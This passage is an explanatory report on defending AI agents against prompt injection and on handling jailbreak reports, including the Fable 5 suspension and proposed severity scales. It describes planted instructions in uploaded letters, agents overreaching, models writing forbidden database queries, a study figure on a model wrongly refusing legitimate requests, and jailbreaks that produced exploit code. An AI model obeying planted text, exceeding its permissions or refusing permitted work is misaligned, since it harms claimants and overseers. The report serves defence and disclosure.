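|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | If it is in the user's message, trigger a listed action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Alter what those actions contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which a later step combines with the others | Distort the answer about its own document |
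| Two models | One model plans and uses tools, and the other reads untrusted text | Distort the values that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Distort values and influence which branch the program takes |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its final reply | Influence the earlier choice of what to look up |

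Map-reduce suits the recruiter who receives a doctored CV. A separate model call scores each CV against set criteria, and ordinary software ranks the applicants by score. An applicant can still inflate their own score with a hidden sentence, much as they could by lying about their experience, but they can't make the model reject everyone else.

For an assistant that writes its own database queries, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having generated code process the results, so that no model reads what the database returns. Instructions planted in records then can't influence the model. But the assistant also can't notice when the results don't answer the question, and a user who gets an empty table may have to work out why. The generated code needs to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it requires, because a hostile user could otherwise have the model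 write code that sends data elsewhere.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several designs. For example, an office that needs a claims assistant is better off with one that can only handle claims.

### Deciding which text may fill which field

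A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that go into it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that separating instructions from data has this limit in general, because hostile data can end up in a tool's inputs even when the agent follows no outside instruction. An email tool is dangerous if a letter can supply the recipient, and much less so if the letter can supply only a rent figure.

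*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents IntentCap, a system that lets each field of an agent's action take its value from only one of four sources: the user's request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions, or whatever the agent finds while working. For example, text from a document can fill the cells of a spreadsheet, but it can't supply the name of the place where the agent will publish the spreadsheet. A model proposes a short-lived permission for each action, and a program that contains no model checks the source of every field before the action goes ahead.

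The program accepted no unsafe action among 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from existing tests. When Zheng and colleagues merged the four sources into one trusted category, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This is good evidence that the protection comes from distinguishing between the sources. The results are preliminary, though, and they have not yet tested complete attacks or attackers who adapt to the labelling.

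Labels protect data only while they stay attached to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent passes text to another, because the second agent may treat everything it receives as its user's instructions. Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in their tests had this cause. Sending instructions and data through separate channels, with the labels intact, brought the attack success rate to zero but reduced usefulness by a further 3.2 points on average. Labels can also be lost when results are saved. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that keeps the labels on saved results, so that a later request can't treat untrusted data as trusted.

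### When a person has to approve

Some actions are too serious to leave to any of these designs. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the guidance calls for a person to approve high-impact actions, and for the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Otherwise an attacker could persuade the agent that a change to bank details is routine.

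However, people often approve commands they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on a study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

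The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding real data might do better. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. That check relies on a model and can fail, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes. But the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, because the same artificial conditions applied at the start. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of bad requests independently, together they would catch only

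$$1 - (1 - 0.136)^2 \approx 25\%.$$

A second signature is therefore a weak remedy for inattention.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who ruled on every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%). Excluding a fairly harmless phone call to the airport, which nearly everyone allowed, the figure is about 32%. The remaining approvals include reading private messages and permanently deleting a file.

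Letting people write their own rules in advance did not help. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The study involved no attacker, so it measures how people respond to an overeager assistant. An attacker who disguised a request might get approval even more often.

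Part of the problem is what the approval screen shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and uninformative requests in 31. A request may show a command without its effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that sometimes the action itself doesn't contain what the person needs to know. For example, "Update payment details" looks the same whether the claimant has changed banks or a stranger is trying to steal her money.

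Designers can ask users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as having users approve a whole plan at once, grouping related actions, or interrupting only when an agent tries to leave its sandbox. Anthropic found that its users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some users presumably rejected plans for reasons other than safety, but they had evidently read them.

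The benefits office could require staff approval only for changes to a claim. The approval screen should show the old and new bank accounts side by side, with a note that the new account number came from an uploaded letter. It should also require staff to call the claimant on a phone number that was on file before the request arrived. Managers could occasionally insert test requests that staff should reject, with payments blocked, to measure how many they catch.

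### Logging and monitoring

David C advises recording enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. An attacker usually has to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal one before it works. These failures are easier to interpret in a tightly limited system than in a general-purpose agent, which routinely makes failed calls in normal use. If an assistant should only look up the logged-in claimant, any call requesting another claim number is suspicious.

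A database that silently removes forbidden rows can hide such attempts, because the query appears to succeed. The office's software should therefore log the query as the model wrote it, before any restriction changes it. It should also log the source of each passage in the prompt, each refused action, and who approved each change. One refusal might be a model's mistake, but staff should follow up by phone if twenty are linked to letters from the same landlord.

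The log will hold claimants' medical and financial details, so it needs access limits and a date for deletion. If the office later uses a model to summarise the log, any instruction planted in a letter will reach that model too, so the model should have no tools.

### The protected benefits office

With these controls, the office's assistant would handle an enquiry in separate stages. The login system determines whose claim the session concerns, and no model can change that. One model reads the enquiry and chooses from a short list of actions, such as reporting a claim's status, answering from the current manual, or passing the matter to staff. Another model, without tools, reads each uploaded document separately and fills in a form with the document's type, its date and any amount. Software rejects entries that don't fit the form, and staff can open the original document.

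When a claimant asks about a claim's status, software fills in a standard reply from the database, so no model reads the free-text notes in the file. The reply appears as plain text, without external images or links. A claimant with an unusual problem will reach a person sooner than before, which takes more of the office staff's time.

The database connection is read-only. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a PostgreSQL system that applies this setting to each connection and caps results at 50 rows by default. The office should also remove write permission from the account itself, so that the assistant still cannot change data if a programmer forgets the setting on one connection. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* adds the precaution of masking identifying numbers in query results. The assistant can then confirm the last digits of a bank account number without receiving the rest.

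The database engine must enforce the rule that limits access to one claimant's records. In a small trial of rules about which rows a user may see, with no attacker present, Fei and Yang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote forbidden queries in 2.8% of cases and DeepSeek-Coder in 50.3%. Sonnet also wrongly refused 9.9%, so relying on the model to enforce the rules would also block legitimate requests.

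| Control | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Changes and deletions through the assistant | Disclosure of records, and wrong answers |
| Access to the current claimant's rows only | Disclosure of a neighbour's file, whoever asks for it | A thief with the claimant's login can see her file |
| Fixed lookups and forms | Invented queries, and instructions that need free text to reach the next stage | A false value in a permitted field, such as the rent |
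| Fixed email templates, sent only to addresses already on file | Case details sent to a stranger | A needless email to a real employer or landlord |
| Plain-text replies | Data leaving through pictures or links | A misleading reply on the claimant's screen |
| Staff approval for changes | Changes that a careful reader would recognise as wrong | Changes that staff wave through, or that a convincing forgery supports |

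Several of these limits work at once against the landlord's letter. The model that reads the letter can't query the database, the account can't open the neighbour's file, and the email tool has no template for sending an address. If the letter still deceives the model, the model can put a wrong date or amount on one tenant's form.

A wrong amount can still cost that tenant her rent money. Forged payslips and false guidance can also get past every control in the table, because none checks whether a statement is true. Staff approval adds little if the approver sees only the figure the assistant took from the forgery. The assistant can collect documents and report the status of a claim, but it shouldn't decide what anyone receives until the office checks such figures against a source the claimant doesn't control.

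## Handling a reported bypass

The benefits office may first learn from an outsider that one of these controls has failed. Suppose a claimant writes that she uploaded a letter and the assistant then showed her part of a neighbour's file. Staff have to act before they know whether she is mistaken or the assistant has been leaking files for weeks.

### The first few days

Staff should first save the evidence: the letter, the full prompt, the model's output, the tool calls, and the versions of the model and software in use. Then they should stop further harm. Switching off the assistant's database lookups means some extra phone calls for the office but is easy to reverse, so staff don't need to wait for proof. Shutting down the whole service is more disruptive, so they should have better evidence before doing that.

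Staff can now try to reproduce the failure on a copy of the system that contains only invented records. One attempt is not enough, because a letter that works one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Staff should also try variations of the letter, since the claimant may have found one instance of a wider weakness. If the letter works, it is a usable attack, and only the people making the repair should have it.

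The think tank CNAS (2026) proposed a similar process for jailbreaks of leading models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency would receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, and test the attack on models from across the industry. They would also assess its severity and authorise publication.

The severity of a bypass depends partly on what it gives people that they couldn't get otherwise. People have few other ways to see someone else's file, so almost anything the assistant reveals from it matters. Hacking advice may already be in a textbook or freely given by another model, so a bypass that produces it may be less serious.

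The repair should address the control that failed. If the database engine was not enforcing the limit on rows, the office has to restore that limit, because blocking the wording of one letter would leave every file open to a letter worded differently. Before reconnecting the database, staff should test the system again with the letter, its variations and a set of ordinary enquiries.

The office then needs to tell different people different things. The neighbour needs to know what the assistant disclosed and to whom. In the UK and the EU, data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a leak that puts people at risk, so the office can't wait for the repair before reporting it. The software supplier needs the technical details, because its other customers may have the same fault. The Frontier Model Forum warns against treating information sharing, incident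 reporting and incident response as interchangeable. If the office sent everyone the same message, the regulator would receive attack text it may not need, and the supplier would receive a claimant's private details. After the repair, the office can publish what failed and how many people it affected, without the wording of the letter.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Handling a reported bypass is much harder when the parties disagree about what it makes possible, as the US government and Anthropic did in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

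On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented.

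The public knows about the government's case mostly from short statements and press reports. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. According to RANE (2026), Amazon had given the administration a report about a jailbreak, and the White House was worried about China's access to Mythos 5. RANE describes the jailbreak as a way to reach Mythos 5, while Anthropic describes it as a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Both accounts may be compatible, because anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would be using the model behind Mythos 5.

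Anthropic complied but disputed the severity. In its statement of 12 June, it described the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find these flaws without any bypass. It objected to such a finding being grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

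Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the code. The weaker models Anthropic tested, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could also produce the demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

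This is good evidence about the particular outputs in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced something more dangerous when applied to other software. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its post doesn't describe testing variants of the technique, which CNAS recommends. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial interest in a low rating. CAISI's researchers did not, and Anthropic reports that they tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

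On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the finding gave attackers very little. The government still had some reason to worry on 12 June, since only safeguards separated the public from the model behind Mythos 5, and one gap could mean there were others. But the government sent the order without its supporting evidence, so Anthropic had to infer which report had prompted it. The order also suited the problem poorly, because a jailbreak can work for anyone who knows it, and the order on its own terms left US citizens free to use the models.

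Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique almost every time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations (more than 100, according to Bove). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In a public post quoted in Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity.

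The suspension itself was what harmed customers. If the benefits office had built its assistant on Fable 5, it would have lost the service on a Friday evening and waited until July to get it back. Anthropic's other models stayed available, but a replacement not tested in the office's system could bring back bypasses that staff had already fixed. The office should therefore keep a second model tested and ready. It should also ask what data the supplier stores. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and for this office that data would include medical details.

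### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that the industry had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. By 3 July, when Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on it, a first version was public. Anthropic calls it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

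| Axis | What it measures | What keeps the score low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Unreliable output that an expert still has to sort |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A technique that works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries |
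| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential |

If $G$, $B$, $W$ and $D$ are the four scores, the provisional level is

$$L_0 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G = 0, \\ f(G + B + W + D) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ converts the total into a level. Reviewers may raise the final level above $L_0$ but may not lower it. They might raise it if no repair is possible soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another known one.

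Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, attackers would have gained a new capability and the jailbreak would be rated above CJS-0. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

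Amazon's finding would presumably also get CJS-0, since Anthropic reports that weaker models could do everything in it. The scale may still be sound, but a company that drafts a scale just after a dispute it would have won under that scale shouldn't be the only one to apply it.

Adding the scores can rank a dangerous jailbreak below a milder one. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A well-known trick that gives attackers slight help with many tasks could score $1+4+4+4=13$, while a secret, laborious technique that gives expert-level help with one kind of attack on power grids might score $4+1+0+0=5$. Anthropic lets reviewers raise the level when a particular output is dangerous enough by itself, but the ratings of some of the worst cases then depend almost entirely on the reviewers' judgement.

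The discoverability score can also change suddenly. It falls to zero if a researcher keeps the jailbreak confidential and rises to the maximum if the technique appears online. Developers should therefore date each rating and review it after any leak.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own rating system, based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Forum, so a shared system could make it harder for them to grade reports by private rules.

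Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of CVSS and two later schemes, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Software security came to use all three because a severity score doesn't measure the likelihood of exploitation or determine the right response. Similarly, the benefits office can't decide whether to switch off its assistant from a jailbreak score alone.

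### Scoring against what attackers can already do

Anthropic's draft measures capability gain against existing tools, and this decision matters more than any other in the draft because a score of zero ends the assessment. The decision is well founded. Without it, developers would still treat the discovery of Log4Shell as an emergency and have less time for jailbreaks that give attackers something new. They would also block more defensive work. Anthropic argues that if many models can find a flaw, defenders benefit when Fable 5 can find and fix it too.

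However, a moving baseline can hide a gradual rise in danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) discusses the same choice in developers' assessments of their own models. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others release models with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline responds to new conditions but may allow what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose each new model, once jailbroken, makes attackers 10% more effective than the best tool already available. Every jailbreak would look minor, yet after ten releases attackers would be about 2.6 times as effective as they were at the start.

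The baseline also depends on other companies' safeguards. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that two of the four models tested could be broken for under $300. If an attacker can cheaply get the same help from one of those models, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little. This reasoning holds for a single jailbreak, since repairing Fable 5 alone wouldn't stop the attacker, but it is unsatisfactory as a rule for the whole industry because two developers could each cite the other's model as a reason not to repair their own.

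0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival scheme that avoids this problem. It rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects, so a weakness common to ten models is treated as urgent. But it could also give a high rating to a technique that produces only what anyone could find with a search engine. The schemes measure different things, so a developer could sensibly record both what an attacker gains today and how many other developers need to fix the weakness. Scoring each jailbreak a second time against a fixed reference, such as what an attacker could do without any language model, would reveal risk creep.

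It is also hard to decide whose existing tools a jailbreak should be compared against. Anthropic's draft gives the highest capability scores to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts. But a novice who can't operate a free vulnerability scanner may gain a great deal from a model that does the equivalent on request. Whether that matters depends on whether the main threat is a few skilled attackers or many unskilled ones, and the draft leans toward the skilled.

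The scale covers only hacking, and Anthropic explicitly excludes fraud and the disclosure of system prompts from it. If a case file leaks, the benefits office would do better to consider how badly the leak could hurt the people in the file and whether anyone can undo the harm.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Outside researchers find weaknesses that a developer's own tests miss, but they often have trouble reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that many developers have no official route for jailbreak reports, that most existing routes require researchers to sign broad non-disclosure agreements, and that developers grade the reports themselves by criteria they don't publish. Researchers may also fear legal trouble, because looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a developer's terms of use. These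 were the arrangements in August 2026:

| Developer | Route | Conditions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty | Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which covers even repaired jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, for hacking with Fable 5 | Open reporting programme | Unpaid, but with no such agreement; researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have coordinated the timing |
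| OpenAI, for the same kinds of weapons | Bug bounty | Researchers must apply and sign an agreement that covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No way to describe the method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak there in October 2025 and received only an automated reply |
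| Meta | None through its vulnerability programme | The programme excludes jailbreaks |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are not neutral, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But most of their complaint concerns published rules that anyone can check. More speculatively, they suggest that developers may ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them. This is plausible, but hard to distinguish from a shortage of staff to handle reports.

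A developer can act quickly on a single jailbreak report even if the general problem remains. In the Fable 5 repair, Anthropic blocked one technique almost completely in less than three weeks, although it accepted more false alarms and doesn't expect any model to become fully resistant. The repair suggests that Google is only partly right that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, which is its reason for not running a disclosure programme for them.

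Non-disclosure agreements have a legitimate purpose, because a researcher who publishes too early gives attackers a working method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer the usual practice in software security, where the researcher stays silent for a limited time while the company makes a repair, and can privately warn other affected companies in the meantime. A software patch often removes the flaw, but variations of a jailbreak may still work after a classifier update. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after the repair or a reasonable delay.

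When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, all of those companies need to be told. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, but the agreement covers only member firms, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports from anyone, grade them by a public standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and later publish statistics. They compare it to the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that submits reports about AI systems to that centre's process, but it still relies on developers choosing to respond.

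CNAS would give much of this work to government agencies, which can test models across the industry and handle classified information. But the June order showed that a report to the government can end with a model's removal from the market. That risk might make some researchers and developers hesitate to report, which is a good argument for having an independent body receive the reports, even if the agencies help assess them.

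The benefits office doesn't have to wait for any of these bodies. It can publish an address for reports about its assistant, promise a reply from a person within two working days, and agree a date after which the reporter may publish. It should also state which tests it permits, such as tests that use only the tester's own claim, and promise not to pursue anyone who keeps to those limits. The claimant who saw her neighbour's file should be able to use the same address, and staff should ask her to delete any copy she kept.
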